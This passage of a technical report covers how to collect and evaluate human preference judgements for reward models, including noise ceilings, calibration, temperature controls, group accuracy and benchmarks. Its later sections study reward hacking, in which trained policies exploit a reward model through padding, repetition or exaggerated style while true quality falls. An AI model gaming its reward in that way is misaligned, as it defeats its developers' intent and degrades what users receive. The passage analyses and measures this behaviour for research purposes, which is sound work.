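### Discussion before voting

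AISI also asks whether annotators should discuss their preferences before voting. Discussion can correct errors, for instance when one person noticed a false claim that the others missed. It can also make people agree with whoever is most confident or talkative, and agreement rises in both cases.

Suppose three people judge items with known answers, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The table compares different ways they might persuade each other, assuming discussion always ends in agreement.

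| | All three agree | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private votes before discussion | 37% | 70% | 78% |
| Everyone follows the most talkative person | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone follows the initial majority | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Anyone who is right convinces the others | 100% | 97% | 97% |

If everyone in a discussion adopts the majority's answer, the average annotator becomes more accurate, but the final label is the same one the developer would get by counting the private votes. The label gets worse if everyone follows the most talkative person instead. Discussion should therefore have to produce more accurate labels than a vote on the private answers, preferably one weighted by confidence.

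Meyen and colleagues compared group discussion with voting in a study of 21 students in groups of three. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks and judged privately whether it came from a fair or a biased coin. The group then discussed the evidence, usually for less than two minutes. Groups were more accurate than a simple majority of the private votes, but only about as accurate as a confidence-weighted vote. Discussion might help more in preference annotation, because an annotator can explain a factual error to the others, which a confidence rating can't do.

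A pilot needs private votes before and after the discussion to tell correction from conformity. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* (Örnólfsson, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Groups of three answered general knowledge questions privately with confidence ratings, discussed them for up to ten minutes, and then answered them privately again. The study modelled each person's final confidence as a weighted sum of all three people's initial confidence. The weights estimate how much each person influenced the others, and because the questions have known answers, researchers can check whether that influence helped.

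Items on which the initial majority was wrong are the most informative about whether discussion corrects errors. If it does, groups should often move towards the minority on these items and rarely abandon a correct majority on other items. A developer can mix items with a wrong initial majority into a batch of ordinary pairs.

Questions of taste have no known answer, but a developer can ask people to vote again privately a few days after the discussion and compare them with a control group that had no discussion. If people return to their first choice more often than the ordinary instability in the control group's votes would predict, they were probably going along with their discussion group. Randomly assigning people to groups provides another check, because a person's lasting opinion shouldn't depend on who else was in the room. Whatever the result, the developer should keep the first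 private votes, since votes cast after a discussion are no longer independent.

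## Measuring the reward model on held-out judgements

A new way of collecting or using judgements is an improvement only if the reward model trained on them predicts held-out judgements better. Every method should be tested on the same pairs, drawn from prompts that don't appear in any method's training data. Most of the measures below also need several separate votes per test pair, even if some methods trained on one label per pair.

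The target determines which measure should decide the comparison:

| Target | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Majority choice | Accuracy against the majority |
| Share of people | Log loss and squared error, with a calibration curve |
| Choice of a person or group | Accuracy on that person's or group's own votes |
| Written rule or fact | Accuracy against an expert's or a program's verdict |

### Accuracy and the noise ceiling

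Accuracy is the share of test labels on which the model scores the favoured response higher. Each label can be a panel's majority choice or one person's vote. Either way, a model that gives the popular response a 51% chance of being preferred gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%.

A perfect model still misses some labels, since the labels depend on who happened to vote. The best score it could expect is the noise ceiling. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. A perfect model picks A and matches a random person's vote 60% of the time. It matches a majority of five whenever at least three of the five pick A, which has a probability of

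10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

The three terms are the chances that A gets exactly three, four and five votes. The table gives the best expected results for other splits and the lowest possible values of two error measures, which the next part explains.

| Share who prefer A | Accuracy, single vote | Accuracy, majority of five | Log loss | Squared error, share of four votes |
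|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.063 |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 0.67 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.047 |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 0.33 | 0.023 |

The ceiling for a test set is the average of the ceilings for its pairs. If annotators split 60 to 40 on half the pairs and 90 to 10 on the other half, a perfect model scores 75% against single votes and 84% against majorities of five. An arm that scores 73% against single votes can therefore gain at most about two more points on that measure.

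Developers don't know the true splits, so they must estimate the ceiling from the votes, and the obvious estimates are too high. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare images from four generators, with five designers judging each pair. The designers split three to two on 46.6% of the pairs. Their first ceiling, 74.1%, is the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the other four, but their formula counts that designer's own vote as part of the majority. Their second ceiling, 76.7%, is the accuracy of a model that is right whenever at least four designers agree and guesses otherwise. If all five designers had voted by tossing coins, both formulas would still have given 69%, although no model could have beaten 50%.

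Agreement between pairs of annotators gives a safer estimate. If a share p of people prefer A, two random people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the rate of disagreement. The vote splits in *TASTE* imply that two designers disagreed on 42.4% of comparisons, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.212. Because (p − 0.5)² = 0.25 − p(1 − p), accuracy against a new designer's vote can be at most 0.5 + √(0.25 − 0.212), or 69.5%.

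Votes also include slips, so raw disagreement overstates real ambiguity, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) points out. The paper proposes saying that a model reaches some percentage of the ceiling only if the claim holds at the conservative end of the estimates. A ceiling computed from raw votes is the limit for predicting what annotators clicked, which is lower than the limit for predicting their considered opinions.

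**Accuracy by level of agreement.** Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on the pairs that matter most. The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained raised overall accuracy from 58.3% to 61.1%. Its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2% on pairs where the designers split three to two, but fell from 67.7% to 65.3% on unanimous pairs. Both changes are small enough to be partly due to chance. Still, most developers would rather lose accuracy on the close pairs, where five different designers might have produced the opposite majority.

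If the target is the majority choice, an alternative fails when its accuracy against the majority is lower than the consensus arm's by more than a preset margin. For the other targets, the same loss matters mainly on unanimous pairs. Accuracy against single votes penalises errors on close pairs less than accuracy against the majority does. Ranking a 60–40 pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy on that pair by 20 points against single votes and by 37 points against a majority of five.

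### Log loss and squared error against vote shares

When the target is the share of people who prefer each response, the test should score the predicted probability itself. Log loss and squared error both do this. Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, computed on test votes. Squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the vote share, and is called the Brier score when the label is a single vote. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning the expected score is best when the prediction equals the true share.

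For squared error, the part due to the model separates neatly from the part due to chance. If a model predicts q, the true share is p and the test has n votes on the pair, then

expected squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) / n

The second term is the noise floor. With a true share of 60% and four votes, the floor is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. A model that predicts 95% for this pair has an expected error of 0.35² + 0.06 = 0.18, and a perfect model has 0.06. Adding votes doesn't lower the floor for log loss, because the loss on a vote share is the average of the losses on the separate votes.

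Halpern and colleagues prove the same point for their ensembles of reward models, where even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has this error on a finite panel. The floor is the same for every arm, so it doesn't change which one wins, but it makes the winner's relative improvement look smaller. If two arms score 0.08 and 0.07 and the floor is 0.06, the second has half as much removable error as the first. The average of s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over the test pairs estimates the floor, where s is a pair's observed share and n is its number of votes. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for using the same votes to estimate the share. A three-to-one vote, for example, contributes 0.75 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.0625.

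Every comparison should include a model that always predicts 50%. Its log loss is 0.693 and its Brier score is 0.25, whatever people prefer. Some trained reward models do worse. Fang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 and tested it on the human preferences in PPE-P. Its Brier score was 0.285 with majority labels and 0.267 with soft labels. Both versions ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, but overconfidence pushed their Brier scores above 0.25.

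An alternative that aims to predict shares fails unless it beats both the consensus arm and the constant guess. The temperature control below shows why beating the consensus arm on raw probabilities isn't enough.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows where the reward model's predicted probabilities are inaccurate. It groups test pairs into bins by the predicted probability that a given response is preferred, then plots each bin's average prediction against the share of votes that response received. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If responses with a predicted probability of 90% receive only 70% of the votes, the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve as the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

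The curve has to use individual votes or vote shares because majority labels can mislead. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which one cluster of items had a true split of 70 to 30, then adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against those labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the true split.

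Good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful. If the order of the responses is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the true share is 95% for half of the pairs and 45% for the rest. A model that predicts 70% for every pair has a calibration curve with a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

Drawing separate curves for unanimous and split pairs makes even a perfect model appear to have such errors. If every pair had a true split of 60 to 40, a perfect model would predict 60% throughout. On pairs where five annotators were unanimous, its preferred response would have won 88% of the time, so the model would look underconfident. Separate curves should therefore group pairs by features known before the vote, such as the type of task.

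### Is the model only less confident?

Majority labels inflate reward margins, so a model trained on separate votes will often have a better log loss simply because its margins are smaller. A developer can get that benefit much more cheaply by dividing the majority-trained model's margins by one number, called the temperature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. It doesn't change any ranking, so accuracy stays the same.

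Dividing a reward model's margins by a single constant can undo most of the inflation caused by majority labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in one kind of pair and 80% do in another. A model trained on unlimited majority labels from panels of five would learn margins of 0.77 and 2.79, and would predict 68% and 94%. Dividing both margins by 2 gives predictions of 59% and 80%.

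When Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref vote, the average margins roughly halved, as they would with a temperature of about 2. Averages can't show whether the margins changed differently on individual pairs, so the control is still necessary:

1. Set aside some pairs with individual votes that no arm used in training and that the final test won't use.
2. For each arm, find the temperature that minimises log loss on those votes.
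3. Divide the arm's margins on the test pairs by its temperature.
4. Compare the arms' log losses before and after.

If the alternative's advantage disappears after rescaling, training on separate votes only made the model less confident. If some of the advantage remains, the model has learned something about which pairs are close. Every arm needs rescaling because the alternative may be overconfident too.

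The first step needs individual votes rather than majority labels, because Tao and colleagues show that majority labels lead to a temperature that is too low. In the artificial example, the temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident when it should have become less confident. They also found that one vote per item works as well as the full distribution of votes, so fitting the temperature doesn't require a large panel.

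Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the size of this mistake on classifiers. Dogah fitted one temperature to single hard labels and another to the label shares from about 50 to 100 people per item, then tested both on other items. The temperature fitted to label shares gave a better Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement averaged 0.003 for images of everyday objects and 0.079 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where people disagree more. On the language task, the temperature fitted to label shares was 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted to hard labels. Using the hard-label temperature in a comparison would therefore leave the consensus arm overconfident and make the alternative look better than it is.

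The closest test on preferences is in *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models that read two responses and state the probability that the second is better. The table gives the squared error between that probability and the share of ten votes that went to the second response.

| Method | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these preferences | 0.116 | 0.178 |
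| The same model with one fitted temperature | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes, with a Brier-score reward | **0.076** | **0.089** |

Fitting a single temperature helped Gemma more than training it on the vote shares of 5,000 prompts. For Qwen, training on vote shares was better by only 0.003. But training also raised agreement with the majority from 81% to 83% for Gemma and from 74% to 83% for Qwen, which a temperature can't do because it changes only the models' confidence. A fairer test would have rescaled the trained models as well. The method that used one vote on each of 50,000 prompts did best on both models, but the variety of prompts may explain its lead. The votes came from another AI model playing random characters, so the results may differ with human votes.

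Some evidence from human labels suggests that training on shares can do more than lower a model's confidence. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on three classification datasets. Soft labels reduced the average divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32%, which lower confidence alone might achieve. But the model's uncertainty about each item also correlated 61% more strongly with the annotators' disagreement. This second result is harder to explain by a temperature, which lowers confidence on every item but hardly changes how the items rank by uncertainty. For reward models, the equivalent check is the rank correlation between the size of the margin and the size of the majority, which no temperature can change.

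### Detecting contested pairs

Some methods promise to flag the pairs on which people disagree. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher "contested" score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. An ordinary reward model has no such score, so Zhang and colleagues used its margin and treated a small margin as a sign of disagreement. For models that predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response, they used

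|mean(A) − mean(B)| − λ (sd(A) + sd(B))

where a low value suggests a contested pair. They chose the weight λ on 500 separate pairs.

Small margins were a poor sign of strong disagreement. On MultiPref, two large public reward models had AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400, compared with 0.615 for the best mean-and-variance model. But treating large margins as the sign of disagreement instead turns the 0.400 into 0.600, so an ordinary reward model with no variance output did nearly as well as the best mean-and-variance model. The test set contained only about 55 strongly contested pairs, so the remaining difference of 0.015 could easily be chance.

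This is probably because "uncontested" pairs include both pairs with a clear winner, which have large margins, and ties, which have small ones. Strongly contested pairs fall in between, so no single cut-off on the margin can isolate them. A variance output should therefore pass two checks.

To test whether the predicted variance adds anything to the margin, the developer can fit two simple classifiers that predict whether a pair is contested. The first uses the margin and its square, so that it can pick out middling values. The second also uses the predicted standard deviations. If the second classifier's AUROC on new pairs is no higher, the variance output adds no information about disagreement beyond the margin. This is a real risk, because Fang and colleagues found that a model trained only on comparisons learned means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated. Such a model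 may flag responses because they score well or badly, whether or not people disagree about them.

A second AUROC measures whether the reward model can distinguish pairs that most annotators called a tie from pairs where annotators had strong preferences in both directions. The test data must include either ties and preference strength or repeated questions. If annotators could only pick A or B once, both kinds of pair produce the same votes, so the test can't be run.

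Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish weak shared taste from opposing camps by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings by five people would produce a cycle for 21% of their prompts. The rate was no higher than that on any of the nine criteria designers used to judge the images, and they concluded that the designers did not form factions. But the test can't detect the simplest kind of division. If three designers rank the images in one order and two rank them in reverse, the three win every comparison and there is no cycle.

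Annotator noise also limits the AUROC. Suppose half the pairs have a true split of 50 to 50 and half have 90 to 10, and a pair counts as contested if its four annotators aren't unanimous. Some even pairs will get unanimous votes, and about a third of the lopsided ones won't. A model that predicted the true splits perfectly would reach only 0.78, so in this example 0.62 should be compared with 0.78 rather than 1.

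### Groups and unseen annotators

Group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the votes of one group's members, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures. Worst-group accuracy suits developers who don't want any group to find the model much less useful than other groups do.

When a reward model gives each response a single score, raising accuracy for one group can lower it for another. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, and the groups prefer opposite responses in 30% of pairs. A model that always matches the larger group's preferences is 100% accurate for that group and 70% accurate for the smaller one, for an average of 94%. Matching each group half the time on the disputed pairs raises worst-group accuracy to 85% but lowers the average to 85% too. Only a model that takes the group as an input could reach 100% for both. A comparison should report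 both average and worst-group accuracy, so that readers can see how much one falls when the other rises.

When there are many groups, the lowest measured accuracy will also be low partly by chance. If ten groups cast 100 votes each and the model's true accuracy is 65% for every group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 58%. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results and compare each group's accuracy between arms. Comparing it with the group's noise ceiling also helps, since a group whose members disagree with one another is harder to predict.

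Accuracy on questions about a group can reveal bias in a reward model, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts the preferences of annotators from that group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and found that accuracy differed significantly depending on whom the question was about. For example, accuracy was 33% for questions about Asian nationalities and 50% for questions about British people.

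**Unseen annotators.** A personalised model can do well by memorising the people in its training data. The test should therefore hold out some annotators, give the model a few of their votes, and score it on the rest. Cai and colleagues did this with 20 random divisions of PRISM's participants into seen and unseen halves. They averaged accuracy over people so that those with many votes didn't dominate the result. For unseen people, a pooled Bradley-Terry model was 64.2% accurate, and six personalised methods from earlier work ranged from 61.4% to 64.5%. Cai and colleagues' own method reached 65.2%, but it used features from a newer reward model than the pooled baseline. With the baseline's features it reached 64.9%, so personalisation itself added about 0.7 points. On summarisation data with 50 votes from each new person, the gain over the pooled model was 1.2 points.

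Eldagla and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a person's own weights have to beat both the shared weights and a stranger's. Their shared weights beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 2.9 points for previously unseen people, so a personalised method compared with that model could show a gain that had nothing to do with personalisation. They also kept all the pairs from one conversation turn on the same side of the train-test split, because if a response appeared in both sets, memorisation could be mistaken for prediction.

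Personal accuracy has its own ceiling, which depends on how consistently people answer. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right only 80% of the time.

### What single-answer benchmarks can show

Researchers often report results on public benchmarks such as RewardBench, where each item has one correct response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say they chose this design for *RewardBench 2* because preference labels are subjective. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, and they checked the answers with programs, AI judges or manual review. For safety questions, they avoided areas where users might disagree about what a model should do.

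A test set without contested pairs is good for checking whether a reward model recognises errors and off-topic answers. However, most alternatives to the consensus label are meant to handle contested pairs better, and this test set can't show whether they do. When each pair has the same label for everybody, a model also gets no credit for predicting a particular group's choice.

Calibration scores on these benchmarks can mislead. When one answer is always correct, the ideal prediction is 100%, so the scores penalise smaller margins. Fang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model had a worse Brier score on RewardBench when they trained it on MultiPref's soft labels (0.209) than on its majority labels (0.194). On the human preferences in PPE-P, the soft labels gave the better score (0.236, against 0.295 for majority labels). Lower accuracy explains part of the RewardBench result, but a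 developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the improvement on PPE-P.

Two newer designs cover part of the gap. RewardBench 2 includes 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model scores higher when it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar ratings. This tests for arbitrary preferences where people should be indifferent, but not for how a model handles questions where people care about the answer and disagree.

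*Personalized RewardBench* has a different right answer for each user, but only one question per user, so it can't test whether a model learns from a person's earlier votes. It also has no vote shares. The rejected responses are slightly worse in general as well as for the user. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The best model reached 76% on one group of topics without any information about the user, so a high score doesn't prove personalisation.

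Benchmarks with one correct answer per item are most useful for checking whether a method has made the reward model less accurate. A method that preserves disagreement should not make the model worse at spotting a false claim or a wrong sum. If accuracy on these items drops, the method has probably taught the model to treat annotators' mistakes as legitimate preferences, or has weakened the training signal on clear cases. Equal accuracy is a good result, and a rise is welcome but doesn't show that the model represents disagreement any better.

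### Signs of failure

The thresholds below are starting points for a test with a few thousand pairs. A smaller test would need wider thresholds because of sampling error. Predicting 65% when the true share is 60% raises log loss by about 0.005. Developers should write down their own thresholds before training any model, and mark which rows apply to their target.

| Measure | Threshold to fix in advance | What failure implies |
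|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | No more than 1 point below the consensus arm | The consensus label is better for predicting the majority choice |
| Accuracy against single votes | No more than 1 point below the consensus arm | The model ranks pairs worse, including some that aren't close |
| Accuracy on unanimous pairs and single-answer benchmarks | No more than 1 point below the consensus arm | The method damages judgements that people share |
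| Log loss on individual votes, before rescaling | Below the consensus arm and below 0.693 | The model hasn't learned usable vote shares |
| Log loss on individual votes, after rescaling every arm | At least 0.005 below the consensus arm | Separate votes taught the model only to be less confident |
| Squared error against vote shares, minus the noise floor, after rescaling | At least 10% below the consensus arm | Any gain is too small to justify the extra votes |
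| Calibration curve against vote shares | Average gap of no more than 5 points | Nobody should read the probabilities as shares of people |
| AUROC for contested pairs, margin plus variance | At least 0.03 above the margin alone | The variance output repeats the margin |
| AUROC for strong splits against ties | At least 0.60 | The model confuses indifference with disagreement |
| Accuracy by group | No group more than 2 points below its figure in the consensus arm | The average gain comes at one group's expense |
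| Accuracy for unseen annotators after a few votes | At least 1 point above both the pooled model and a stranger's weights | The model memorised its annotators or learned only shared tastes |

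## Measuring the policy trained on the reward

A reward model can meet every threshold in the table above and still produce a worse policy. People cast the held-out votes on responses that already existed, but reinforcement learning generates new ones and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The policy therefore drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. To find out whether an alternative helps, a developer has to train or steer a policy with each arm's reward model and compare the results.

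### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Accuracy depends on where the test pairs come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy they were about to train (on-policy) and pairs from an existing dataset (off-policy). Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels and stood in for true quality. They built a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. The table shows four of the six.

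| Reward model | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on off-policy pairs only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The model in the third row was the least accurate of the five trained models on the policy's own responses, though it would look like the best of them on an ordinary benchmark. Models of this kind gave the policy a poor training signal and tended to cause reward hacking.

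The last row shows a different problem, low reward variance. Reward variance is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the average, and raises it more the further above they are. If four responses score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the ranking may be perfect, but the policy hardly changes. The squeezed model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of which the researchers designed to break the usual link, so they show that accuracy can fail to predict how much a policy improves, but not how often this happens.

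This matters for soft labels, which shrink the margins. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on one scale first, which cancels a uniform shrinkage. Without that step, the shrinkage changes the training. The policy maximises

average reward − λ × distance from the starting policy

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling λ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a fully trained policy then ends up only a quarter as far from its starting point. An experiment that uses the same λ for a majority-label arm and a soft-label arm may therefore compare a policy that has moved a long way with one that has barely moved.

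Errors also differ in how much damage they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training generally makes a response more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. If a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order but scores both below that average, the mistake does little harm. Underrating a mediocre response can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy settled on it and stalled. When its reward was cut to −1, the policy moved directly to the best response.

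### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Three groups have used many reward models on policies and checked whether the more accurate ones gave better results. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2, and Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did it for Preference Proxy Evaluations, the source of the PPE-P votes used in several experiments above. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each of four small policies. PPO, in the second row, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

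| Study | Reward models | Use | Judge of the policy | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven benchmarks | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Flat, except among weak reward models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 blind human votes | Correlation of 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Rank correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

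Accuracy predicts best-of-N results well because best-of-N uses only the ranking. The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the 0.87 figure is weak evidence about two arms that differ by a point or two. Most of the benchmarks covered mathematics, coding or general knowledge, where questions have right answers, so they can't show how a policy handles contested questions.

With PPO, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies. Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family mattered more. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even when they topped the benchmark. Every arm should therefore start from the same base model, preferably the policy's own.

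Frick and colleagues' study is the most relevant to preference labels because people judged the results. They used each of nine reward models to label responses from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained a copy on each set of labels and put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days. Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the outcome best, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did (a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.77), perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. But with only nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before picking out the best.

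The differences between the nine policies were also small. Users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four scored slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error.

Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts used to train the policies, which makes their results the most discouraging. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the outcome better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Accuracy can rule out a bad reward model, but it can't show which of two decent ones will train the better policy.

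### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning at matched distance

Best-of-N is the easier test to run. The developer draws, say, 64 responses to each of 500 new prompts from the starting policy, then uses each arm's reward model to select one response per prompt from the same set. If two arms select the same response, nobody needs to judge it. Reinforcement learning is slower and less stable, but it tests the reward model on responses that the starting policy would rarely write.

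Both tests move the output away from the starting policy, and the usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response from the trained policy has a probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The divergence, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over many responses. For best-of-N, it can be calculated directly as ln N − (N − 1)/N if no scores are tied. The last column below gives the gain in true quality from a perfect reward model, in standard deviations, assuming response quality is normally distributed.

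| N | Distance in nats | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

If a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and the two followed a joint normal distribution, the gain would be 60% of each figure and would keep growing with N. A fall in quality means that this relationship no longer holds among the highest-scoring responses. In an experiment, reward hacking appears when the reward model's score keeps rising while an independent score levels off and then drops. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical review, lists repetition, padding and exaggerated style among the visible signs of reward hacking.

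Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to measure this. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of people. It labels the training pairs for smaller reward models and later judges the policies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the distance, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The table applies the formula to two invented arms, X with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and Y with α = 0.9 and β = 0.4.

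| Distance in nats | Gain for X | Gain for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.90 |
| 4 | **1.31** | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.23 | **1.38** |
| 36 | 0.62 | **1.10** |

One arm may score higher at short KL distances from the initial policy and another at long ones, so a comparison at a single checkpoint could favour either. A developer should save checkpoints throughout training, plot the independent score against distance for each arm, and compare the curves at several fixed distances as well as at their peaks. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning need separate plots, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N both improves and over-optimises at shorter distances. They also found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

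Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the independent score. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not eliminate the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

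A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates this in a small artificial problem, where true reward rose and then fell, and retraining the reward model along the way made it rise again. In a comparison of arms, a few hundred new human votes on pairs of responses from each trained policy would show how much accuracy each reward model had lost.

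**How far the data allow.** Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. If quality has a standard deviation of σ, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the distance in nats, M is the number of pairs compared and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than the logarithm allows brings no more benefit and risks reward hacking. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

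For a fixed number of votes, the formula gives a higher ceiling when the votes are spread over more pairs. Suppose one arm collects one vote on each of 10,000 pairs and another collects five votes on each of 2,000 pairs. With p = 1, the logarithm is 9.9 for the first arm and 8.3 for the second, so the second should stop about 1.6 nats earlier and has a ceiling 8% lower. Extra votes on a pair make its label more reliable, but they don't raise this ceiling. However, the theory assumes that everyone shares a single true quality score, so it leaves out any benefit from learning how people differ.

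### Majority labels, soft labels and reward hacking

Fang and colleagues ran both tests on reward models that use votes differently. They compared majority labels, soft labels, the plain mean-and-variance (Gaussian) model and the three versions of the two-threshold method. They trained three-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and used them with a one-billion-parameter Llama policy. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter gold model, judged the responses to 500 held-out prompts.

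In best-of-N sampling with N from 1 to 64, the majority-label, soft-label and plain Gaussian models gave similar results. In PPO training, the gold scores of the majority-label and plain Gaussian policies soon fell, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The two-threshold policies stayed stable and scored well throughout.

Here, a developer choosing by RewardBench accuracy would have wrongly picked the majority-label model, which scored 75.9% to the soft-label model's 71.7%.

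This is the most direct evidence that keeping the votes can protect a policy from reward hacking, but it has a competing explanation. Every arm used the same penalty, with λ = 0.02. Majority labels produce larger margins, so unless the researchers first put the rewards on one scale, the penalty restrained the majority-label policy less and let it move further. The plain Gaussian model's scores have no fixed scale, which could explain its decline in the same way. Plotting the gold scores against the distance each policy moved would separate the two explanations, because a lower score for the majority-label policy at the same distance would implicate its labels. The experiment also covered only one small policy and one gold judge.

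### Gold models and fresh human raters

A gold reward model is inexpensive and perfectly consistent, so it is useful for studying how reward hacking develops. But it is poorly suited to evaluating methods that preserve disagreement, because it gives each response a single score. In the Pell Grants example, a gold model that had learned the average over all users would score a brief mention of the grants as a small loss, even though the mention raises the minority's score from 0 to 0.7.

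A gold model can also share the reward model's faults. If both overrate long answers, the policy can raise both scores by padding its responses. Older automatic measures are even weaker. Gooding and Mansoor report that a reward model trained on a range of agreement levels led to better summaries, but they measured this with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. In their data, ROUGE's rank correlation with experts' ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.59, depending on the version and the quality being rated.

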